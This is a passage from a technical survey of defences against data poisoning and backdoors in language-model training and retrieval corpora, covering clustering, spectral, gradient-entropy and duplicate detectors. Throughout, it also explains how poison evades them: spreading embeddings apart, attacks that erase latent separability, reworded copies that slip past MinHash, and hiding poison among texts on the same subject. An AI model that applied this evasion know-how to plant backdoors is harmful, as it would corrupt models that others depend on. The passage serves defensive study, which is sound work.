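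The results also depended heavily on the embedding model and the distance measure. Against the same attack on the same collection, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the poison with its default embedding model, 41.6% with a closely related model and 92.6% with a third. Replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance, without first scaling the arrows to the same length, raised the share missed from 9.6% to 31.6%. Jin and colleagues could choose the best settings because they knew which documents were poisoned. A laboratory checking a state's delivery would have to choose without knowing that, and the documents might be in a language that the embedding model handles badly.

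In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how closely poisoned documents cluster among those a system retrieves. They took 100 questions from each of three collections and applied three attacks to each question. In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another on average than to the benign ones. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents in a single group.

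The average distances are better evidence than the 896 figure, since benign documents could also be closer to one another than to poison. Poisoned documents averaged between 0.22 and 0.52 apart, depending on the attack and collection, while benign ones averaged between 0.65 and 0.68. The poison was more tightly packed, though by much less in some attacks than in others.

But these were a handful of documents already retrieved for one question, and the poisoned ones gave the same false answer. In a full corpus, every document has millions of possible neighbours, and many clean ones will have a close match. Even in the small sets, similarity between clean passages led to wrongful removals. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded copies of correct passages to retrieval results that contained no poison, GuardRAG removed 36% of the clean passages, up from 11%, and the system's accuracy fell from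 90% to 72%.

### When the poison varies

Poisoned documents in a retrieval database have to resemble the question they target, so their embeddings are close together. Poisoned training documents may need to repeat something, such as a trigger or an opinion, but they don't have to match a question, so the rest of each document can be about anything.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly the signal fades. Suppose each poisoned document's embedding is a weighted average of a part that all of them share, with weight s, and a part of its own that is unrelated to the others, with weight 1 − s. If both parts are arrows of length 1 at right angles, the similarity between two poisoned documents is:

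s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The similarity is 0.99 when the shared part makes up 90% of the weight, 0.5 at 50%, and about 0.01 at 10%. Real embedding models do not average this exactly, but a shared sentence in a long document will usually have little effect on its embedding. A poisoned batch that mixes recipes, court reports and football news would therefore scatter across the corpus as ordinary text does.

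Varied wording can have much the same effect even when the subject stays the same. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of retrieval databases, used 588 injected documents that were uniform in stance but varied in expression. The median similarity between an injected document and its nearest neighbour in the same group was 0.798, compared with 0.772 for 1,478 human-written documents. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the human-written group was bigger and so gave each document more possible matches. Still, no threshold could separate two groups this similar without many errors. None of the injected documents had a near-duplicate (a similarity above 0.95), while six of the human-written ones did.

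CleanBase's average miss rate rose to 96% when attackers knew the detector's embedding model and used it to spread their documents apart. Groups of one or two documents go undetected by definition.

### A test on fine-tuning data

Retrieval is a favourable setting for clustering, and results on training data are much worse. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematical material but made the trained model more likely to reveal other people's contributions. Furukawa and Oprea ran three detectors of unusual text on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. One learned a description of normal text from its embeddings, one converted embeddings into a different set of features, and the third used models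 trained on tasks involving words and whole sequences.

They scored each of the nine combinations by its F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Since about 2% of the examples were poisoned, flagging 2% at random would give an F1 of about 0.02. Five of the nine combinations caught no poisoned examples. The best had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. One combination had a slightly higher recall, 0.400, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned, which is no better than chance.

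The best detector was far better than guessing, but its precision depended on poison being fairly common. It flagged about 1.3% of the benign examples. At the same rates, if a delivery of a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the detector would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 13,000 clean documents. Its results also depended on which text it examined. Its F1 fell to 0.139 when it examined instructions and responses together, and it found no poison when it examined the instructions alone. A laboratory would not know in advance which part to examine.

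### Same subject, different claim

Whether a document looks out of place also depends on the documents around it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested retrieval poison about breaching computer security on two collections. Scoring documents by their distance from the centre of the collection gave an F1 of 0.182 on Wikipedia articles but only 0.014 on questions and answers about security. A second method, which clustered search results to find documents that appeared together unusually often, fell from 0.182 to 0.003. Thornton calls these results exploratory, and the comparison used only nine attacks per collection. The direction of the difference makes sense, because security terms are less unusual in a security forum than in an encyclopaedia. A state controls everything in its delivery, so it can place poison about tax law among thousands of honest texts on the same subject.

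Separating documents more finely by subject would not solve this, because a true claim and a false one can be about exactly the same thing. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a user asked which county the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Of the ten passages retrieved, five gave the wrong county, four supported the right one, and one was irrelevant. The two passages closest to each other were both true. GuardRAG put the nine relevant passages in a single cluster and removed them all.

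Embedding models mostly learn to place texts on the same subject together. The name of the county is a small part of each passage, so changing it barely moves the embedding. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns of a similar problem in retrieval, where poisoned documents are so close to the user's question that a check using embeddings alone could mistake them for relevant clean ones. A harmful instruction in an otherwise normal engineering manual would probably be just as hard to detect. To find it, a person, or a model that compares the claim with other sources, has to check the content.

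### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents one of the newest filters for whole corpora, which tries to avoid relying on any single type of anomaly. Li, Xiao and colleagues argue that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another during training. An attacker can make each example look normal but cannot remove this shared influence without weakening the attack. Their filter looks for signs of that influence in collections of images paired with text.

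TraceGuard embeds the images and the texts separately, then computes six measures for each pair. Several measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts. One counts how often a phrase recurs across the corpus, and another tests whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better with the texts of similar images. TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and looks for pairs near the top of several. It uses the pattern of agreement among the rankings to decide how many pairs to remove, so the user does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

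Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. A high removal rate did not always stop an attack. In one case the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before.

Its limits matter more for contributed corpora than its averages do:

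- When the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. In the 250-document experiment, the poison was less than 0.01% of the training data.
- It removed 5–10% of corpora that came from one source and contained no poison, and 20% of a clean corpus with mixed sources. A national delivery of newspapers, statutes and school books is a mixed corpus.
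- Its performance varied with the choice of embedding model, and attackers who knew the method could hide most of their poison from it, in some cases at the cost of a much weaker attack.

Five of TraceGuard's six measures compare an image with its text, so only the count of recurring phrases could be used on a plain-text corpus. Laws published in two languages might provide pairs to compare instead, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

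## Spectral signatures: finding the direction in which poisoned documents differ

Clustering misses poisoned documents that share one small feature and differ in everything else, because no two of them lie close together. Spectral methods look for the shared feature. If a trigger shifts 250 embeddings slightly in the same direction, the shifts add up across the group, even when each is too small to make its document stand out.

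### The original algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label and record the activations of a late layer for each. This list of numbers, R(x), is the example's representation.
3. Subtract the group's average representation, R̄, from each one.
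4. Find the top singular vector, v, which is an arrow of length 1 pointing along the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average measured along v alone.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain the model from scratch.

The dot in step 5 means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each representation has only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). An example at (3, 4) after centring scores (1.8 + 3.2)² = 25, while one at (4, −3) scores (2.4 − 2.4)² = 0. Both are five units from the average, so a detector that measured only that distance would rank them equally.

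The user has to supply an upper bound on the amount of poisoned data, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that much data, whether or not any is poisoned.

The method depends on v pointing towards the poison. Tran and colleagues argue that training a classifier tends to make this happen, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so the model learns to represent it strongly. When they applied the same calculation to the images' raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

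### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poisoned share of a group, and let Δ be the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations. Mixing the two populations adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the distance is 10 units, the extra variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. When the extra variance is large compared with the ordinary variation, v aligns more closely with that line.

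Tran and colleagues call the two populations ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off distance along v does two things: fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. They prove that this holds whenever

Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,500, ε is 1/11 and the gap has to be at least 8.1σ. The method can still succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

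The original experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. In the 16 main runs, the team added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of one label's images. The trained models gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images. One round of removal took out every poisoned image in nine runs and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

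In one run, adding poison to the cat images raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The team also merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", to see whether a more varied group would hide the poison. When the attacker's chosen label was pets, the method still removed all the poison.

### SPECTRE and the whitening step

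The direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the poison. In a national corpus, it might separate statutes from football reports. Suppose clean documents have a variance of 100 along that direction and 1 along a second direction, and that 5% of the documents carry poison that shifts them by six units along the second. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 ≈ 1.7 to the variance along the second direction, raising it to 2.7. The algorithm still picks the first direction and scores every document by where it falls between statutes and football reports.

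*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) fixes this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, clean examples would then have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the poisoned direction would stand out with an overall variance of 2.7.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If they measure the variance of all the data, including the poison, whitening shrinks the 2.7 to 1 ratio and erases the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that after ordinary whitening all directions look alike, so the algorithm finds the poisoned one only by chance. SPECTRE therefore estimates the average and the variances with a robust statistical method, which is designed to stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt.

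The theoretical guarantee for robust estimation requires a number of examples that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions in each representation. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each label had only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first compresses the representations to far fewer dimensions, typically under 100, choosing the number automatically. Keeping too few dimensions can discard the direction that holds the poison, while keeping too many makes the robust estimate unreliable. After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example by a compromise between its distance along the top direction and its overall distance from the centre, because a strong attack can leave traces in several directions.

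On CIFAR-10, the original method worked against 500 poisoned images carrying a simple trigger but failed against 250. With 125, the attack succeeded on 63% of triggered images with no defence and on 83% after the original method had run, because the method had removed clean images and left the poison, increasing the poison's share of the data. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to zero in this case and to 0.2% or less in the other eight versions of the attack, including those that spread the poison's signal over several directions. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison in their own runs with 250 images, so the original method's success evidently depends on the particular trigger and labels.

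Hayase and colleagues also tested the steps separately. Of the 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening, and 124 with the robust estimate.

### What pretraining text lacks

Like activation clustering, the method relies on class labels, which pretraining text lacks. A laboratory could divide the data into comparison groups instead, but these cannot make a model amplify the trigger the way the labels did in the classifier. A language model in pretraining predicts every token in a document, and the trigger may affect only a few of those predictions. If the laboratory represents a document by the average of its tokens' activations, a trigger that affects 2% of the tokens moves the average only 2% as far as it moves those tokens.

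Both methods also need a model already trained on the suspect data. A ready-made embedding model would avoid this training, but it has never learned the backdoor, so its representations may barely reflect the trigger. The laboratory could instead train a small model on the delivery, run the check and discard the model. In the 250-document experiment, the smallest model learned the backdoor from as few documents as the largest, so a small model might well learn it here too. The experiment did not test whether a small model's representations would separate the poisoned documents from the clean ones.

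### How a large corpus dilutes the signal

Even with good representations, a few hundred poisoned documents can go undetected in a large enough corpus. Suppose m of n documents are poisoned, the embeddings of clean documents have the same variance, σ², in every direction, and the poison shifts each poisoned document's embedding by a distance Δ in the same direction. Because m/n is very small, the poison adds about mΔ²/n to the variance in that direction.

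Clean data will also vary slightly more in some directions than in others by chance. A standard result from random matrix theory puts the limit of what can stand out from this chance variation at an extra variance of σ²√(d/n). Setting mΔ²/n above that limit and rearranging gives:

Δ/σ > (nd)^(1/4) / √m

The table applies this to 250 poisoned documents and 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size. Its last column gives the gap that would satisfy the condition Tran and colleagues proved. That condition is much stricter because it guarantees that the scores separate and does not assume equal noise. Both gaps are in units of σ.

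| Documents in the group | Shift at which the poisoned direction begins to stand out | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 1 million | 10.5 | 155 |
| 1 billion | 59 | 4,900 |

For comparison, an ordinary document in this model lies about 27.7 units from the centre, the square root of 768, give or take 0.7. A shift of 59 would put the poisoned documents about 65 units out, where a simple check of distance from the centre would already have found them. A shift of 10.5 moves them to about 29.6, which such a check might just detect, and a shift of 3.3 moves them only to 27.9, which it would miss. The spectral method is therefore most useful in small groups, where it can detect a shared shift too small to notice in single documents.

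The calculation is optimistic in several ways. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and whitening only partly corrects this. Batches of legitimate documents, such as 250 weather bulletins, also create distinct directions. At the thresholds in the middle column, the poisoned direction is only just detectable, so the scores would still rank many clean documents above poisoned ones.

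Dividing a delivery into small comparison groups helps only if the poison is concentrated in one of them. Suppose a laboratory splits a million documents into 100 groups of 10,000. If all 250 poisoned documents are in one group, the necessary shift falls from 10.5 to 3.3. But it rises to about 33 if the attacker spread them evenly, because each group then contains only two or three. The laboratory would therefore have to run the check on the whole delivery as well as on the groups, and preferably group the documents in more than one way.

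### Tests on code models

Researchers have tested the method on language models for code, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined how to tune it in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They fine-tuned two fairly small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to describe Python functions in plain English. The backdoor made the models give a fixed, false description. The trigger was the same in every poisoned example, varied at random, or was adapted to each function. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set.

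Most earlier work on code had followed Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who scored examples along the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues compared this usual setting with 27 others, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data removed. At 1% poison the usual setting stopped all three attacks. At higher rates, the attack success rates after removal and retraining were:

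| Trigger | Poison | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Identical | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied at random | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied at random | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Suited to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Suited to each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, although their figures show a lower success rate in only five. They also picked the best settings after seeing which ones worked, which a laboratory could not do.

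The number of directions mattered most when poison was scarce. At 1% poison, settings with at least ten directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, against 98% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but well within the margin of error. The pattern fits the dilution calculation, since scarce poison adds little variance and is unlikely to dominate the top direction. Poison in a contributed corpus would probably be very scarce, so a laboratory should start with many directions.

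The results at a 1% poison rate were good, but every setting removed 10% or 15% of the training set, so at least nine-tenths of the examples removed at that rate must have been clean. A delivery with 250 poisoned documents in a million has a poison rate of 0.025%, one-fortieth of the lowest rate tested, and the laboratory could hardly discard a tenth of a national archive to find them.

No single model's representations were best either. CodeBERT's worked better against the identical and randomly varied triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against the triggers adapted to each function. Le and colleagues found that the poisoned functions the method missed were, on average, longer than those it caught when it used CodeBERT and shorter when it used CodeT5. A document's length can therefore affect its score for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

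The team also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 cut the success rate from 100% to 50% for the randomly varied trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the trigger suited to each function. The identical trigger still succeeded every time. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test included few examples, but they give little reason to think that results from older models carry over to newer ones.

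### Image poison that leaves no separate group

Spectral methods can work only if a model represents poisoned and clean examples differently. Several image attacks have removed most of that difference.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Of the 900 images with the affected label, 100 were poisoned. They gave the original spectral method the affected label and had it flag 135 of these images. It caught none of the poisoned images in eight of ten tests, and caught 55 and 8 in the other two. The attack still cut average accuracy on triggered images from 99% to 44%. They attribute the failure to the representations, which barely separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

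In most of these experiments, the researchers trained only the model's last layer. The representations therefore came from a network that had never trained on the poison, so training could not amplify the trigger as it had for Tran and colleagues. A laboratory that used a ready-made embedding model would be in a similar position.

Tan and Shokri's *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) went further, by making poisoned and ordinary inputs as hard as possible to tell apart in the model's internal representations. The attack in *WaNet* (2021) also left no separation between poisoned and clean images in their scores along the top direction. The paper suggests that older backdoors stood out because a few artificial neurons dominated the model's response to the trigger. However, both attacks assume that the attacker controls the training process, which a state that only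 delivers text does not.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) covers the more relevant case, in which the attacker controls only some of the training data. It compares two new attacks with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 images with the attacker's label. Separation was measured by the silhouette score, which is higher for more distinct groups.

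| Measure | Six earlier attacks | First new attack | Second new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Poison removed by the original method | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE | 1–8% | 69% | 95% |

The trigger dominated the model's representation of a poisoned image much less, so the representation partly reflected the image's ordinary content. The poisoned images had also largely lost their strong common shift, and they scattered among the clean ones. Whitening amplifies a shared shift, so it cannot help much when little of that shift remains.

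The evasion had limits. Even without a defence, the first attack succeeded on only 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89% for the older attack it was based on. Both new attacks became much easier to detect when Qi, Xie and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000. Even at 150, a boundary drawn with knowledge of which images were poisoned could partly separate them from the clean ones. But a defender does not have that knowledge, and an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents has no reason to send thousands.

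### Scoring gradients instead of representations

In *GradSentry* (May 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues describe a newer detector that does not compare documents with one another. It examines each example's gradient, the set of changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly improve its predictions on that example. The researchers argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient points in a few main directions, while a poisoned example also has to link a trigger to an unrelated response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

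GradSentry takes the gradient for the model's final layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities, and keeps a portion of it to save computation. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, the strengths of the gradient's main directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the anomaly score is their normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

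H is 0 if one direction holds all the strength, 0.5 if four directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. The detector sets its threshold in the valley between two humps in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear valley.

GradSentry solves several of the earlier problems. It needs neither class labels nor a model trained on the suspect data, and a document's score does not depend on how many clean documents surround it. In the main tests, on fine-tuning sets of 3,401 to 5,000 question-and-answer pairs with 10% poison, it caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and filtering reduced the attack success rate to zero each time. It also caught all the poison at shares as low as 1%.

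False alarms varied more across datasets. On WebQA, a collection of questions from web searches, a little under half of the flagged examples were clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran the detector on data with no poison, it flagged 10.6% of WebQA but less than 0.6% of each of the other three datasets. In a million clean documents, the WebQA rate would produce more than 100,000 false alarms, while each of the other rates would produce fewer than 6,000.

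The threshold would also be a problem at low poison rates. Two hundred and fifty documents in a million would not form a visible hump, so GradSentry would probably fall back on 0.7. The best threshold in the experiments ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the model and dataset. A laboratory could choose a better value by scoring a clean reference corpus whose text resembled the delivery.

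All four attacks in the tests aimed to make the model add a fixed, irrelevant ending to its answers. Zhao and colleagues say that this ending dominates the gradient. GradSentry may therefore be detecting an abrupt change of subject, and a planted response that fitted its context might produce a more ordinary gradient. The team also tested attackers who knew the method and tried to dilute the signal, and GradSentry still caught all of their poison. The team did not test attackers who optimise the poison directly against the entropy score, and it limits its claim of robustness accordingly.

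Computing power is not the main obstacle to using GradSentry on a contributed corpus. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, or 6 to 14 hours for a million examples on one processor. Full documents would take longer than short questions and answers, but a laboratory could divide the work among many processors.

The signal may not exist in pretraining text, a question Zhao and colleagues leave for future research. Their explanation assumes that clean examples share a task, such as answering questions, whereas a pretraining corpus has no single task beyond predicting the next token. The gradient for a document is also the sum of contributions from all its tokens. A long, varied, clean document could spread its gradient over many directions and score as high as a poisoned one, while a short passage planted in it might hardly change the total.

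## Duplicate and repeated-pattern detectors

Duplicate detectors look for text that occurs more often than it should. They compare the wording of documents directly, so they need no embeddings, activations or gradients. Poison might contain repeated text because models learn mostly through repetition. *Merlin* (2026) cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies in the training data, so each tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount. The 250-document experiment also depended on repetition, since 250 poisoned documents succeeded but 100 failed.

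However, the repeated part may be no more than a trigger or an opinion. The choice of detector depends on what the documents share:

| What the poisoned documents share | Detector that can find it |
|---|---|
| The whole text, character for character | Exact hashing |
| A long passage | Suffix-array search |
| Most of their wording, as in a filled-in template | MinHash |
| A short, rare string | Word and phrase counts |
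| Only a meaning | None of these |

### Exact copies and long shared passages

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, and adding even a comma almost certainly changes it. The laboratory computes one number per document, sorts the numbers and looks for repeats. This avoids comparing every pair of documents, which would take about 500 billion comparisons for a delivery of one million.

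Exact hashing takes little compute and removes a lot of web text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, used it to eliminate 66% of input documents before running slower methods. But exact hashing misses copies with even trivial differences. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on 13,197 messages people had sent to a chatbot, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash flagged 31.32%.

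A suffix array finds passages shared by otherwise different documents. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs twice begins two suffixes, and sorting brings those suffixes together. Here the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

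In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all the documents in a dataset into one sequence, sorted its suffixes and looked for adjacent suffixes that shared at least their first 50 tokens. In C4, a large collection of web text, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times, although C4's creators had already removed duplicates.

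The 50-token minimum stops common expressions from matching, but it also excludes triggers of only a few words. A five-token minimum would find many triggers, but also a vast number of stock phrases. For short strings, the laboratory needs to know whether a phrase is unusually common, not just whether it occurs twice.

### MinHash and the chance of a match

MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording. It first breaks each document into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct n-grams they share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined.

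The sentences "the court finds for the tenant" and "the court finds for the landlord" share four of their six distinct two-word runs, a similarity of 0.67. They share one of their three distinct five-word runs, a similarity of 0.33. Longer runs make the measure stricter, but at either length it counts only shared wording and does not reflect that the judgments are opposites.

Calculating this for every pair would take too long, so MinHash estimates it:

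1. Apply a hash function to every run in a document and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat with many different hash functions, which gives each document a short list of numbers.
3. Divide the list into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as a match if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

For any one hash function, each run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest result. Two documents therefore have the same smallest result with a probability equal to their similarity, s. All r numbers in a band agree with probability sʳ, and no band agrees with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance of a match is:

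P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used runs of five words and 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, aiming to catch documents that were at least 75% similar. At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.100, so the chance of a match is 1 − 0.900¹⁴, or 77%. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which takes about 80 times as many hash functions and gives a sharper cut-off:

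| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

A sharp cut-off suits data cleaning, which aims to delete close copies and keep everything else. The looser setting has an advantage for detecting poison. A batch of 250 poisoned documents contains 31,125 pairs. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the FineWeb setting would flag about 1,660 pairs on average, and Lee and colleagues' setting about 13. Some documents might match no others, but the laboratory needs only part of the batch to start an investigation.

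These figures assume that the laboratory compares all the documents with one another. To save memory, developers often split a dataset into parts, called shards, and remove duplicates only within each shard. *DataComp-LM* (2024) ran MinHash across several whole datasets that had been deduplicated this way. In one collection of two billion documents, deduplicated in 16 shards, this would have removed another 45%. If a laboratory split a delivery containing 250 copies into 16 shards, each shard would hold about 16 copies, and at least one would survive in each. A laboratory looking for poison should compare all the documents in a delivery with one another and with other states' deliveries.

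### Counting words and short phrases

A word-frequency detector flags documents containing words that are much more common in a delivery than in a reference corpus. It measures this by dividing each word's count in the delivery by its count in the reference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on fine-tuning data. They gave words missing from the reference a count of one, to avoid dividing by zero, and set the ratio threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset.

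Suppose the delivery and the reference each contain one million documents, and 250 of the delivered documents are poisoned. Counting the documents that contain a string, rather than every occurrence, prevents one repetitive document from distorting the result. The ratio then depends on how common the string already is:

| String in all 250 poisoned documents | Clean delivered documents containing it | Reference documents containing it | Ratio |
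|---|---|---|---|
| An invented word | 0 | 0 (treated as 1) | 250 |
| An uncommon surname | 400 | 400 | 1.6 |
| "according to the ministry" | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.01 |

The invented word is easy to spot. The ministry phrase is harder because the poison adds only 250 occurrences, and two clean collections that each contain the phrase about 20,000 times would typically differ by around 200 anyway.

A high ratio does not prove tampering. If a minister took office after the laboratory assembled its reference, the minister's name might appear in 3,000 delivered documents and no reference documents. The name's ratio would be 3,000, twelve times that of the invented word. The same method can also wrongly flag most of a dataset. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues set a word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean data, and it flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset on a different subject.

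Counting single words also misses a trigger made of common words that rarely occur together. Counting runs of two or three words can reveal it, but a corpus has far more distinct runs than distinct words, so many more will be missing from the reference by chance. Ignoring runs found in fewer than, say, 50 documents would remove most typing errors but keep a run that appeared in 250.

Another approach is to check whether a word predicts something it shouldn't. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) does this for text classifiers by testing how strongly each word or word pair is associated with one label. In a set of film reviews split equally between positive and negative, a neutral word found in 250 reviews should appear in about 125 positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 8. If it appeared in 245, it would be about 15 standard deviations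 above the expected number. The test can flag a fairly common word if its association with the label is strong enough. Pretraining text has no labels, so a laboratory would have to choose another property to test, such as a sudden switch of language after the word.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector, TRACE, that looks for phrases that recur across the documents retrieved for a question and also strongly affect the model's answer. The second condition would rule out many harmless stock phrases, but testing it requires a question to put to the model, and a contributed corpus doesn't come with one.

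### What models memorise from altered copies

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data, leaves many altered copies in place. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these copies, which they call fuzzy duplicates, add to memorisation.

The team generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and selected about half at random. It inserted each selected passage into a book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with alterations, then trained existing models further on the books. To measure memorisation, the researchers tested how well the models' token probabilities distinguished the passages they had seen from the others. Comparing the results with those from exact copies showed what fraction of an exact copy each altered one was worth:

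| Alteration | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover four models of roughly one to three billion parameters. The other rows come from one of these models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, and the range for paraphrases covers three paraphrasing models.

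MinHash may have almost no chance of detecting an altered copy that is still valuable for training a model. Suppose someone replaces 10% of a document's words at random. A run of five words survives only if none of the five changes, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each version has 100 distinct runs, the two share about 59 out of a combined 141, so their similarity is 0.42. With 14 bands of 8 hashes each, MinHash has only a 1.3% chance of matching them.

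A laboratory could regroup the same 112 hash functions into 28 bands of 4, which would raise that chance to 58%. This would also produce more matches between honest documents. For two documents with a similarity of 0.2, the chance of a match would rise from almost zero to about 4%.

Altered copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books and other text whose creators had removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and searched 5% of the collection for similar ones. From this sample, they estimated that each chosen passage typically also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few facts. Deleting every shared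 run of 50 tokens would still have left about 2,500 copies within 20 edits.

The experiment also gives some support to duplicate detectors. The models memorised mostly through shared tokens, and shared meaning added little. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorisation. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements damaged the meaning. A poisoner who wanted a model to memorise a particular passage would therefore do best to keep much of its wording in each copy, and a sufficiently sensitive detector could find those copies.

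But memorising a passage is different from acquiring a backdoor or an opinion. A model can learn to favour one valley's pears without memorising any article about them, and Shilov and colleagues did not test how rewording affects that kind of learning. They also used fairly small, already pretrained models, and note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

### From deleting copies to investigating them

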